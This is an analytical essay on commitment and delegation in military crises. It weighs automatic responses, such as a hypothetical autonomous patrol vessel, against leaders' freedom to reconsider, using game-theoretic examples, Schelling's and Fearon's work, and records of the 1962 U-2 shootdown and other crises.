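Voters seem to care why a leader changes course. For *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues described a foreign invasion to 2,226 people in a 2014 online survey and varied the US president's response. When the president promised to stay out and did so, 51 per cent approved. When the president threatened to send troops and then did not, only 29 per cent approved. But approval rose to 65 per cent when the president backed out citing new information that the conflict was not in American interests, and military experts agreed. That was higher than if the president had never made the threat. The respondents, like voters in a real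 crisis, had no way to check the information. This result is encouraging for a leader who has really learned something, but it also weakens Fearon's public promise as a way of tying hands, since a leader with a plausible excuse may lose no approval by breaking it.

Autonomous weapons can give governments an excuse to avoid escalating a crisis, provided leaders are still free to accept it. In a scenario from Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia says its targeting software may have malfunctioned. Nobody can tell whether this is true, but the United States, which does not want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, can accept the story and call for a diplomatic solution. China made a similar excuse, though not about software, after it took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in 2016.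 Scharre told the Carnegie Council that China blamed someone junior and gave the drone back.

### Obeying an order and defeating its purpose

Armed forces already have a way to deal with plans that no longer fit the situation. A commander gives subordinates a short statement of what an operation is meant to achieve, called the commander's intent. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* quotes Marine Corps doctrine as saying that this allows subordinates "to depart from the original plan when the unforeseen occurs" in a way that still serves their superiors' aims. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* likewise defines a mission as a task together with its purpose. Suppose a captain orders a platoon to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot reach the town behind it. If the enemy wades across a mile downstream, a lieutenant who stays at the bridge carries out the task but fails to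 protect the town, which was its purpose.

The patrol vessel's task is to fire on ships that cross the line, and its purpose is to keep the neighbour from taking the sea behind it. If the vessel sinks a coastguard cutter with a dead engine, it has done its task, but the neighbour now has a grievance, some sympathy abroad and perhaps a reason to send its navy.

People can follow instructions as literally as machines do. On 26 October 1962, ten days into the Cuban missile crisis, staff at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California test-launched an Atlas intercontinental missile because the launch was scheduled, without checking with the White House. In *Army of None*, Scharre discusses this alongside General Power's unauthorised broadcast two days earlier. A machine would not have improvised as Power did, but it would have launched the Atlas. Since human officers launched it, the episode is better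 evidence against unthinking obedience than against machines.

Writing for CNAS in 2021, Horowitz and Scharre gave "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" as an example of guidance that people could follow and AI could not. That claim is out of date, because current AI models can interpret such instructions. A patrol vessel carrying such a model might well hail the cutter first. But it would no longer be applying a fixed rule, so the neighbour could hope for leniency again, and the ministers would have to guess how the model would interpret their instructions.

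Commander's intent only partly supports the case for flexibility. It lets a subordinate depart from the wording of an order to serve the leader's aim, whereas a minister who has lost her nerve may be giving up the aim itself. The doctrine is also mainly for battle. Scharre accepts that leaders generally want tighter control of their forces in a crisis, when small actions can have strategic consequences, although he thinks that leaving subordinates no room for common sense risks disaster. Even the Marine Corps manual quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's warning that boldness in defiance of an express command is a dangerous offence.

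### An adversary who has studied the rule

An adversary has to know about a rule to be deterred by it, but can then also look for ways around it. Michael Carl Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich, made a related point in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* in 2014, about uncrewed aircraft that search for targets deep in enemy territory. These aircraft have to compare what their sensors detect with information loaded before the mission, so the enemy has a strong incentive to spoil the comparison. It could move important equipment next to a hydroelectric dam, disguise weapons as things the aircraft may not attack, or deploy large numbers of decoys. Haas thought it might even make a forbidden target look like a permitted one, presumably so that the aircraft's owner would be blamed for destroying it.

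The neighbour could try the same things at the line. If the vessel fires on every ship that crosses, the neighbour can anchor a warship ten metres short of the line, or send a boatload of journalists over it. If the ministers add an exception for ships with engine trouble, the neighbour's cutters will fake engine trouble. A human captain might become suspicious at the third breakdown in a week. Leys argues that making a weapon perfectly predictable makes it vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy, so some unpredictability will always remain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a weapon for commitment, because the adversary has to know what will trigger it.

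Adversaries can study leaders as well as rules. A government that has watched the minister back down twice has some reason to expect her to do it again, and it can advance in steps that are each too small to be worth a war. Haas shows that rigid rules have weaknesses, but not that they have more weaknesses than a leader whose habits are well known.

### Less time to think again

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons make unwanted escalation more likely. Their argument begins with speed. A weapon that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't, so armed forces have a reason to leave the reacting to software. In a severe political crisis, two states might station swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, by evading or perhaps by shooting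 back before the other side destroyed it. The software might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame, and the shooting could begin before anyone had checked. (How two such swarms would react to each other is harder still to foresee.)

Altmann and Sauer cite Cold War false alarms as evidence for the value of checking. Several times, American and Soviet warning systems indicated nuclear attacks that were not happening. The causes included sunlight reflecting off clouds and training tapes loaded by accident. Each time, people checked and held back. They had time because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers and cruise missiles took hours.

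Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous weapons to make deliberate attacks more tempting. Swarms put no soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to defend against, which together favor whoever attacks first. Haas described a related pressure in The National Interest. If the weapons are much harder to find and defeat once they operate autonomously, an adversary has a reason to disable them before then, so their owner has a reason to activate them early. That may lead the adversary to activate its own.

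These forecasts rest largely on analogies with Cold War false alarms and with trading programs that have crashed markets. Altmann and Sauer accept that the escalation mechanisms they describe would not operate against an adversary without such weapons. Leys is less pessimistic about patrols over disputed territory, where he thinks autonomous aircraft may make crises more likely but less dangerous. Leaders would send them where they would hesitate to send pilots, but losing one would cause less anger. He contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China took a US underwater drone that December.

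Much of Altmann and Sauer's case is also about speed, which is a separate issue from commitment. A patrol vessel that broadcast a warning and waited six hours before firing would commit its owner just as firmly as one that fired at once. The delay would leave time to find out about the cutter's engine, but that would help only if someone could still stop the vessel.

### What each side has to show

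So far, the case for flexibility starts from a crossing that has already happened. Supporters of binding reply that a leader's freedom to reconsider affects how many crossings there are. If the neighbour knows that the minister may think again, it has a reason to cross and find out whether she will. It will also give her an excuse not to respond, such as a cutter that appears to have broken down, so the cutter may be drifting there because she has an override.

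Some experimental evidence suggests that an adversary is more likely to back down when nobody can reconsider a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked more than 100 British members of parliament about a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO came to Estonia's aid. The MPs were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down if an automated system would carry out the threat. The effect is modest, and the researchers told the MPs that the system existed, whereas a real adversary would have to find out for itself. Schwartz and Horowitz still oppose automating nuclear launch.

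A state that wanted the full benefit of an automated response would have to give up the power to call it off. Leys considers American weapons in South Korea that would strike automatically if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. To convince South Korea that Washington would not call them off, their designers would have to make them cut all contact with American commanders when the strike began. A computer glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war the United States did not want.

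The case for binding holds only if the adversary knows about the rule and believes it, and if accidents, disguises and false alarms hardly ever trigger the response. In the patrol vessel example, where one crossing in twenty is accidental, the harm from firing must be less than 19 times the benefit of deterrence. If the response were nuclear and its harm were a million times that benefit, accidents would have to be rarer than about one in a million. Even this calculation favors binding by assuming that a leader who is free to choose deters nobody.

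Defenders of flexibility have to show that leaders who depart from their plans have usually learned something, and early enough to act on it. They also have to show that the extra challenges adversaries make when a leader is free to change course do less harm than the mistaken attacks she prevents. A record of wise decisions in crises is not enough, because some of those crises might not have happened if the leader had been bound to a planned response.

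In The National Interest, Haas puts the burden of proof on those who want autonomous weapons, especially where nuclear weapons are involved. That seems right when nobody can undo the response. A leader who wrongly holds her fire can usually fire the next day, unless the enemy has killed her or destroyed her forces, but she can't take back a missile that has landed. Haas's rule is harder to justify for a response that does little lasting damage, such as jamming an intruding drone's radio link.

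## The case for binding only part of the response

A leader can bind only part of her response, an option the arguments so far have mostly left out. The patrol vessel example shows what she might gain. The payoffs here are invented and replace the earlier ones. If nobody crosses the line, both states get 0. If the neighbour crosses on purpose and the vessel holds its fire, the neighbour gains 10 and the vessel's owner loses 10. If the vessel fires, each state loses 100. The neighbour is tempted to cross in half of all crises. An accidental crossing does no harm unless the vessel fires.

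A minister who is free to choose will hold fire, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. The neighbour knows this and crosses whenever it is tempted, so she loses an average of 5 per crisis. If the vessel fires automatically, and the neighbour believes that it will, the deliberate crossings stop. But the vessel also fires on ships that cross by accident, and she loses 100 each time. If accidents happen in 5 per cent of crises, her average loss is again 5, so the automatic response is worth having only if accidents are rarer than that.

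A small chance of gunfire is enough to keep the neighbour away. If the vessel fires on a crossing ship with probability q, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q to the neighbour on average, which is positive only when q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Schelling made the same calculation with different numbers. Someone could therefore cancel the response in almost 10 of every 11 cases, and the neighbour would still stay behind the line.

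The owner would then lose only about 9 on average from an accidental crossing, because the vessel would usually hold its fire. The arrangement would be better than leaving the minister free as long as accidents happened in fewer than about 55 per cent of crises. For a vessel that always fires, that limit would be 5 per cent.

A prudent designer would leave a wider margin. If the neighbour stood to gain 20 from crossing instead of 10, it would cross unless the chance of gunfire was above 1 in 6. A vessel that fired on 1 crossing in 5 would still deter it, and the owner could tolerate accidents in up to 25 per cent of crises.

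### Who controls the cancellation

None of this works if the minister decides when to cancel. Suppose she announces that she will stop the vessel ten times out of eleven and let it fire the other time. Whenever a cutter crosses, she loses 10 if she stops the vessel and 100 if she lets it fire, whatever she has announced, so she stops it every time. The chance of gunfire is then zero, and the neighbour can work this out, so she is back to losing 5 per crisis, with the added risk that the armed vessel malfunctions.

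Schelling made the more general point that anyone who says they may act admits that they might not, and that they have kept the power to decide.

The chance of cancellation therefore has to depend on something other than the minister's wishes. One option is for the vessel to wait only a short time after detecting a crossing, perhaps four minutes, in which the duty officer might reach the minister on nine nights out of ten. She would cancel whenever she could, but the threat would remain because the officer would sometimes fail to reach her in time. Another option is to require a second person, such as a retired judge, to approve each cancellation. The judge might refuse one request in ten.

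Either arrangement could weaken over time. The minister has reason to sleep beside the telephone and buy a second radio. These are sensible precautions, but each brings the chance of gunfire closer to zero. The neighbour has reason to help her, for example by crossing at noon on a working day after ringing her office to say that a cutter is on its way. The government could also replace the judge with someone more agreeable. Schelling wanted the uncertainty to come from something that neither side could fully control, and a telephone line does not meet that standard very well. A random-number generator in the vessel's software would come closer, but few ministers would want to explain it to the public after a sinking.

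Partial binding has one advantage over a leader's discretion. If a minister who is free to choose lets a cutter pass, the neighbour learns that she backs down, but if the vessel holds its fire only because a call got through in time, the next crossing is as dangerous as the last. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn is no evidence that the game is safe. If each crossing carries a 10 per cent chance of gunfire, the chance of gunfire at least once in ten crossings is about 65 per cent. But the advantage assumes that the neighbour knows the risk of each crossing. After ten quiet crossings, it might reasonably suspect that the true chance is much lower.

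### A smaller response

A leader can also bind herself to a response that is certain but mild. Schelling showed that, in his simple model, threatening a fraction of a punishment has much the same effect as threatening the whole punishment with a fractional probability. A person who has only a grenade, and wishes it were tear gas, can make the threat smaller by threatening only a chance of using it, while someone who has tear gas can make a smaller threat without involving chance.

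The patrol vessel might carry a device that tangles the propeller of any ship that crosses. Suppose using it reduces each state's payoff by 12, on top of the effects of the crossing. A deliberate crossing then leaves the neighbour with −2, so the neighbour stays away. Each accident reduces the owner's payoff by 12, so the device is worth having if accidents happen in fewer than about 42 per cent of crises. That is close to what the gamble with the gun achieved, without the risk of war. Schelling added that a smaller punishment need not reduce both sides' losses in proportion. If the device reduced the neighbour's payoff by 12 but the owner's by only 3, it would be worth having however often accidents happened.

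The minister would still need to bind herself, because after a crossing she would rather lose 10 than 13. But she would have less reason to break this commitment than one involving gunfire. The gamble makes most sense when every available response is too large, as may be the case with nuclear weapons.

Owning a mild weapon can weaken a threat if the leader is free to choose between weapons. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who cannot be sure who attacked her. If she acquires a weaker weapon, she may use it in doubtful cases where she would previously have used the stronger one, and potential attackers then have less to fear. She can do better by committing never to use the weaker weapon. Adding a more destructive weapon always improved deterrence in the model, although Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the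 model leaves out other objections to nuclear threats, such as the danger of making first use seem normal. The problem with mild weapons arises only for a leader who would otherwise have used the strong one, so a minister who would never fire the gun loses nothing by acquiring the propeller device.

### Challengers whom no threat will stop

Some deliberate challengers can't be deterred, although the example has so far assumed that all of them can. A neighbour's government may face a coup if it looks weak, or a nationalist captain may ignore his orders. The table compares the owner's average loss per crisis under different assumptions. In it, the free minister always holds fire, and the partly bound vessel fires on one crossing in ten.

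| Assumption | Free minister | Vessel always fires | Vessel fires one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 2% of crises | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Accidents in 20% of crises | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Accidents in 2%, and a tenth of tempted challengers cross regardless | 5 | 7 | 1.15 |
| Accidents in 2%, and half of tempted challengers cross regardless | 5 | 27 | 4.95 |

Even without accidents, a vessel that always fires is worth having only if fewer than one in ten tempted challengers would cross regardless. For a vessel that fires one time in ten, the limit is just over half. The partly bound vessel does well in the table because the example assumes that firing is ten times as bad as giving way and that a small chance of gunfire deters everyone who can be deterred. If the neighbour doubted that small chance, the results in the last column would be much worse.

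### Faked breakdowns

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes how states probe one another's commitments by combining faked accidents with small advances. They stop a convoy or fly over a border, and say it was a mistake if they meet resistance. If they meet none, they carry on and do a little more next time. Almost no state would start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered over its border, so every commitment has some threshold below which it does not apply.

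Schelling suggested a partial response. A state that cannot build a reliable tripwire might get some of the same effect from "an occasional booby trap placed at random". The patrol vessel example supports this. If a small trespass gains the neighbour 1 instead of 10, a 1 in 101 chance of gunfire is enough to make it not worth trying. A vessel that fired on one crossing in ten, large or small, would therefore deter small steps even more strongly than large ones. But the minister would be even keener to cancel, since she would be risking 100 to avoid losing 1. The vessel would also fire on some ships that really had broken down.

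A second person with good judgment could help with that. If the retired judge refuses to cancel in 20 per cent of cases that look deliberate but in only 2 per cent of cases that look accidental, an open challenger faces a 20 per cent chance of gunfire, well above 1 in 11. The owner would lose only 2 on average in a genuine accident, so the arrangement would be better than leaving the minister free even if every crisis involved an accident.

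The neighbour can respond by faking engine trouble. If the judge is fooled more than about 61 per cent of the time, the chance of gunfire drops below 1 in 11 and crossing is worthwhile again. If the disguise always works, the judge has to treat every crossing alike, and the owner again faces the condition that accidents must happen in fewer than 55 per cent of crises.

Baliga and colleagues studied this kind of uncertainty in general, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack. The defender receives a signal about whether anyone attacked and who it was, then decides whether to retaliate. The signal may be a false alarm, point to the wrong attacker, or miss an attack. Each potential attacker weighs what it would gain from attacking against how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation.

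One study found that a defender who commits herself in advance faces fewer attacks from every attacker. But under her best rule, she may retaliate less after some ambiguous signals than she would have if she had not committed, because once the threat deters attacks, a larger share of the alarms are false.

The same thing happens at the line. When the minister is free to decide, deliberate crossings happen in 50 of every 100 crises and accidental ones in perhaps 2, so about 4 per cent of crossings are accidents. Once the threat deters deliberate crossings, nearly all those that remain are accidents. The judge would see one genuine breakdown after another and might start approving every request, and a patient neighbour could wait for that to happen before crossing deliberately.

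Better evidence doesn't always help a defender who is free to choose her response. In one example, an attacker strikes a quarter of the time. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that proves the attacker's guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, she is more inclined to suspect a false alarm and retaliates less often, so the attacker now strikes a third of the time. A defender who could commit to a response in advance would avoid this, because she could always keep the rule she would have used without the new evidence.

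Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender gains from retaliating against the right attacker, so her only worry is hitting the wrong one. The minister, however, would rather not fire even on a proven trespasser. Their results are therefore more useful for deciding how a rule should treat doubtful evidence than for working out how a reluctant leader could make the rule credible.

### Binding the signal and leaving the response free

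Every arrangement described so far commits the state to some chance of a response its leader may not want. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the state bind itself only in how it signals its resolve before an attack, and remain free to choose whether to fight.

In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger may want. At the start, the defender does not know whether it will value that thing enough to fight for it.

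1. The defender publicly adopts a rule that assigns a visible action to each level of resolve. One action costs nothing, such as staying in port, and others cost something, such as holding a naval exercise.
2. The defender privately learns its resolve, and takes the action that the rule assigns.
3. The challenger sees the action and decides whether to attack.
4. If the challenger attacks, the defender is free to fight or give way. A resolute defender fights and an irresolute one gives way.

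Without a rule, the defender chooses its signal after learning its resolve, which is the method Fearon called sinking costs. This method is expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that the stretch of sea is worth 10 to an irresolute state, and that the certainty of a fight would scare off 60 per cent of challengers. An irresolute state would gain 6 on average by passing itself off as resolute, so it would be willing to spend up to 6 to do so. A resolute state therefore has to spend 6 to set itself apart.

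With a rule, a resolute state doesn't need an expensive signal, because an irresolute state has committed itself to a different signal and cannot copy it. The two signals only have to look different, so the state can make the costly one as inexpensive as possible. Suppose it costs 1.

The state can also choose which signal goes with which level of resolve. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it will turn out to be resolute, a rule that makes it hold the exercise when resolute costs 0.8 on average, while a rule that makes it hold the exercise when irresolute costs only 0.2. So when high resolve is more likely than not, the best rule reverses the usual meaning of a costly signal. The state stays in port when it is resolute and holds the exercise when it is irresolute, so the exercise signals that it will not fight.

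An irresolute government would prefer to skip that exercise, so something has to hold it to the rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws or automated algorithms. They point to the DEFCON alert levels, which specify military preparations for each level of threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara noted that the Soviet Union would see at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An algorithm might issue warnings that lead to costly actions, or even use up ammunition and equipment itself without hurting anyone.

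It is less clear how an algorithm would measure resolve. Radar can detect a ship, but a government's willingness to fight depends largely on what its leaders think, and leaders who supply that information can misreport it. Sawada and colleagues also assume that the defender cannot depart from the rule, and they leave the case where it can change the plan or intervene in the algorithm to future research. The minister's override raises the same problem, although a failure here would make an exercise misleading rather than sink a cutter.

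The rule reduces the defender's loss from signalling resolve without changing the probability of war. With or without it, the challenger learns whether the defender is resolute, so war happens only when a resolute defender faces a challenger that would attack even knowing this. Tying hands never makes war less likely than this, and often makes it more likely. As in Fearon's model, a penalty for backing down that is large enough to make an irresolute state fight leads to war in some cases where that state would otherwise have conceded. If the penalty is too small to prevent bluffing, challengers start to test threats they would otherwise have respected, and some of them end up at war with a resolute state.

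Tying hands still gives the defender a better average result than signalling, even under the rule, if the penalty can be large enough either to make an irresolute leader fight or to deter bluffing. This is because nobody in the model then incurs the penalty. In the example, a bluff gains 10 when it works, which is 60 per cent of the time, and incurs the penalty otherwise. The penalty must therefore be at least 15 to deter bluffing, which is more than the stretch of sea is worth to an irresolute state. If such a state would lose less than 15 by going to war, a penalty equal to that loss would be enough to make it fight.

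If leaders cannot create a penalty that large, the rule does better no matter how likely the state is to be resolute, provided that a signal exists that is not too burdensome to send. Sawada and colleagues think this is the more realistic case, because the evidence that leaders are punished heavily for backing down is weak. The survey in which voters forgave a president who cited new information also supports this view.

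Two features of the model affect how far it applies to the patrol vessel. First, all attacks in it are deliberate, so it leaves out the main drawback of an automatic response, which is firing on ships that cross by accident. This makes tying hands look better than it is. Second, the rule helps only a state that would sometimes fight. Once a defender has signalled that it is irresolute, every challenger attacks. A minister who would always rather lose 10 than 100 has no resolve to reveal, so she would gain nothing from the rule.

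### Nuclear weapons and computer networks

Governments that delegate in practice also have to decide which actions to hand over. Feaver and Geers compare nuclear weapons with cyber operations, starting with three aims American leaders had for their nuclear forces. They wanted the weapons to be usable at any time, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without authority. They also wanted civilians to control them far more closely than other weapons. Pre-delegation helps keep the weapons usable but makes the other two aims harder to achieve.

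A government can ease this conflict by narrowing what it delegates. By 1968, US plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or could not be found during an attack, so an attack by one country could have led to the destruction of both. In October that year, President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

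Feaver and Geers see three reasons why cyber defence might also need pre-delegation. An attack can do its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence, so they expect some of the defence to be automatic. Attackers often use new methods, which makes it hard to write narrow conditions in advance, so the instructions may have to be looser than the nuclear ones were. And few political leaders understand the technology well enough to direct a response as it happens.

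They also see two differences that count against it. A cyberattack rarely threatens a country's survival, and its effects are often temporary or reversible, so a country loses less by waiting to decide. It is also much harder to tell who is responsible. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into US military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A system with authority to retaliate at once against the apparent culprit could have attacked Iraq.

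Feaver and Geers find delegation easiest to justify for defence, as with nuclear weapons. A defender can block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it, and a mistake does little harm. They would require firm evidence of who was responsible before any significant retaliation. Action against the computer an attack is coming from, whoever controls it, falls between these two. They would allow it when there is no time to consult and waiting would do irreparable harm, but would keep its effects as small as possible. A commander might stop only the hostile program, because the same machine might serve a hospital. Shutting down the whole computer would be a later step, and a physical attack on it would be reserved for extreme cases.

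The United States has since gone further in at least one respect. In 2018 it gave the head of US Cyber Command authority over many decisions about cyber retaliation, with little need to consult the rest of the government.

By these standards, the patrol vessel could hail the cutter, film it and perhaps jam its radio without human approval. It could not fire without approval, because a crossing does no immediate harm that only gunfire would prevent, and there is time to call the minister. But actions that are safe to delegate tend to be ones an adversary can tolerate. Jamming the radio will not deter a neighbour that expects to gain 10 by crossing, unless the neighbour would lose more than 10 from the jamming.

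## Do leaders do in a crisis what they planned to do?

In the patrol vessel example, the minister always wants to hold her fire because the invented payoffs give her no reason to fire. Real leaders may be more likely to follow their plans. If they usually do, binding them adds little except the risk of accidents. Otherwise, the value of binding them depends largely on whether they change their minds because they have learned something or because they have lost their nerve.

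The best-known case of leaders departing from their plan in a crisis dates from 27 October 1962, when a Soviet missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later recalled that President Kennedy's advisers had agreed before the flight to attack, without meeting first, if they lost the plane. He said they changed their minds after losing it because the shootdown might have been an accident. Scharre repeats this account in *Army of None* to illustrate the idea that a program reflects what people wanted when they wrote it, but the records and tapes confirm only part of the account.

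### The plan of 23 October

On the morning after President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba, McNamara brought him a plan for responding to the loss of a U-2. Kennedy secretly taped the meeting, and *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* is Zelikow and May's transcript. The Strategic Air Command was following each flight minute by minute, and could tell Washington within about 15 minutes if a plane had gone off course and probably why. Eight attack aircraft were on alert, and McNamara believed he would recommend sending them against the surface-to-air missile site responsible. "If that is your decision", he told Kennedy, the aircraft could destroy the site within two hours of the shooting, and Washington could announce the loss of the U-2 and the destruction of the site almost together.

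Kennedy liked the idea. He said they would have to take out the first site, and then warn that they would attack all the others if they lost another plane. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that anyone could tell which site had fired, though he didn't think it mattered much.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, then asked what should happen if nobody could reach the president in time. Kennedy delegated the decision to McNamara, provided the evidence clearly ruled out a malfunction. McNamara repeated the terms: "Only if you're unavailable and only if it's clear." Like Eisenhower's instructions, the delegation applied only when the president couldn't decide.

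Two written records of the meeting leave the decision to retaliate with Kennedy. Bundy's note, the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), calls the plan approved but describes an expectation that advisers would recommend immediate retaliation. It adds that a wider attack on the SAM sites was "expected, but not definitely decided". The record by John McCone, the director of the CIA, is slightly firmer. In this document, the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, the president would make "a prompt decision for retaliation". That makes retaliation sound settled, but Kennedy would still have to give the order. Neither these records nor the tape mentions an agreement to attack without meeting first.

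The tape and Bundy's minutes also differ on whose action would count. On the tape, Kennedy's condition is that the loss was a military action "against us". In the minutes, it is very clear evidence of hostile *Cuban* action. By 27 October the advisers assumed that Soviet crews manned the SAM sites, so a system that applied the minutes literally might have treated the condition as unmet. McNamara would presumably have ignored the discrepancy, if he noticed it.

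The Joint Chiefs had started the same morning with a rule that called for more patience. They agreed to keep flying after a first loss and to consider attacking the SAM sites only after a second, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23*.

### What Kennedy did on the 27th

The timetable was the first part of the plan to fail, because Anderson's plane went down in the morning but the president's advisers did not get confirmation until a meeting that began at four in the afternoon. Bundy asked whether they could hit one site that night. "No, it's too late", McNamara answered, according to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, which the journal *International Security* published in 1987.

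Most of those who spoke wanted to strike the next day. McNamara proposed destroying the site at dawn, and Taylor also urged an attack. McCone wanted to send Khrushchev a violent protest and a threat to remove all the SAM sites if the firing continued. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, preferred hitting one site to issuing an ultimatum. Someone pointed out that they had told their NATO allies they would do this. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, reminded Kennedy that they had promised counteraction that very day against any interference with surveillance flights.

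At first Kennedy went along with them and talked about carrying out the reprisal unannounced. By the evening he no longer favored it. When the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, asked about the site that had shot down the plane, Kennedy replied that they didn't yet know that site was responsible. He wanted to "keep tomorrow clean". Reconnaissance planes would fly on Sunday, and if the Cubans or Soviets fired at them again and Moscow had sent no satisfactory answer, the United States would destroy all the SAM sites on Monday. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) adds that he did not approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the lost plane.

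Kennedy's stated reasons were practical. Destroying one site would leave the next pilot exposed to all the others, and he saw little use in what he called half doing it. He was also waiting for a reply to the offer he had just sent Moscow.

Nobody in the published transcript argues for waiting because the Soviets might have fired by accident. There was some doubt about whether the plane had been shot down at all, but McNamara wanted to announce that it had, since they needed "an excuse" to attack the site. A speaker named Johnson said that a Cuban gun crew might fire through indiscipline, but that for a Russian crew to fire a SAM "is not any accident". (This was probably the diplomat Alexis Johnson, as the transcript calls the vice-president LBJ.)

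He was wrong about that, in a way. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) describes how the Soviet commander in Cuba had forbidden his men to act without his explicit confirmation. When the commander fell ill and his deputies could not reach him, they gave the order to fire themselves. McNamara's article in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) says that the shooting went against Khrushchev's orders, a fact Americans learned only from later testimony. That later knowledge may have shaped McNamara's memory of the day.

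So did Kennedy change his mind, or had he kept his freedom all along? The evidence supports both descriptions.

He had delegated the decision only for times when nobody could reach him, and he was available on Saturday the 27th, so he had no order to cancel. But he had said on Tuesday that they would have to take out the first site, and he departed from that on Saturday by leaving it alone.

A machine running Tuesday's plan would not have reconsidered it. It would have correctly detected that hostile fire had brought down the plane, and it would have sent eight aircraft to kill Soviet soldiers a day after Khrushchev had privately offered a way out.

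That offer is the strongest reason to think that Kennedy had learned something. On Tuesday he had no settlement to lose, but by Saturday Khrushchev had suggested in a letter that the missiles could go in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and had publicly demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Fear mattered too. McNamara described how an attack on Cuba could lead to a Soviet attack on Turkey and then a NATO response against the Soviet Union, though the advisers could have worked out most of this on Tuesday. Kennedy himself, talking about his allies, remarked on "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow".

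Khrushchev agreed on Sunday to withdraw the missiles, so nobody knows whether Kennedy would have carried out the new plan for Monday. The commentary published with the transcripts concludes that Kennedy would not have gone to war. Glaeser thinks an invasion was more likely than not if Khrushchev had held out, because Kennedy would have faced so much pressure at home. By 7 November, officials were drafting a new rule for responding to an attack on a surveillance plane. The State Department's *November 1962* lists separate proposals from the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon official Paul Nitze.

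### A tanker at the line

That same evening, Kennedy faced a problem much like the cutter's. The Soviet tanker *Graznyy* was approaching the quarantine line, although Khrushchev had said that his ships would stay away. McNamara had argued that afternoon that letting it pass and also stopping the surveillance flights would make the United States look too weak. Kennedy agreed to let the tanker through if it came, and to close the line to every Soviet-bloc ship after that. He then put off deciding whether to intercept it until the next day.

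Oil was not yet on the list of banned goods, so the published rule did not require Kennedy to stop the tanker. His advisers did not want a fight over it, but they had learned nothing to show that it was harmless. This decision looks more like reluctance than the U-2 decision does.

The Soviet officers who fired at the U-2 went further than planned. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, shortly before the shooting, their commander had told Moscow that his forces would use all available anti-aircraft weapons "in case of a strike against our sites". No strike came, but the deputies fired at a plane that was taking photographs. Soviet air-defence crews had long rehearsed on the assumption that bombers follow reconnaissance planes, and Glaeser thinks this habit, along with panic and a sleepless night, helps to explain why the deputies fired.

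### Leaders who did what they had said

Some leaders have kept inconvenient promises. In March 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, publicly guaranteed Poland's independence. Germany invaded on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later, after a delay that infuriated Parliament. The public commitment seems to have made it harder for Britain to back down, as Fearon's model predicts. But Britain did very little fighting on Poland's behalf that autumn, and the guarantee failed to protect Poland's independence.

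Kennedy's warning is a milder case. On 4 September 1962 he said that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and McNamara wrote that the president knew he had to act consistently with that warning. Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed in private that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing. But Kennedy had not said what he would do, so he was free to choose a quarantine over an air strike.

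President Lyndon Johnson came closer to following a prepared response rule. American officials had drawn up a list of targets in North Vietnam for reprisals. When Viet Cong fighters attacked an American base at Pleiku in February 1965 and killed eight Americans, Johnson ordered air strikes within hours. He had declined to retaliate after two earlier attacks, at Bien Hoa in November and on a Saigon hotel on Christmas Eve. By February, most of his advisers wanted to start bombing anyway. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later compared incidents like Pleiku to streetcars because another would always come along. A leader who follows a plan may only be doing what he already wants, so Pleiku is poor evidence that having a plan determines what leaders do.

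(Germany's war plan of 1914 is the most notorious case of a government following its schedule, though the difficulty there was largely one of stopping.)

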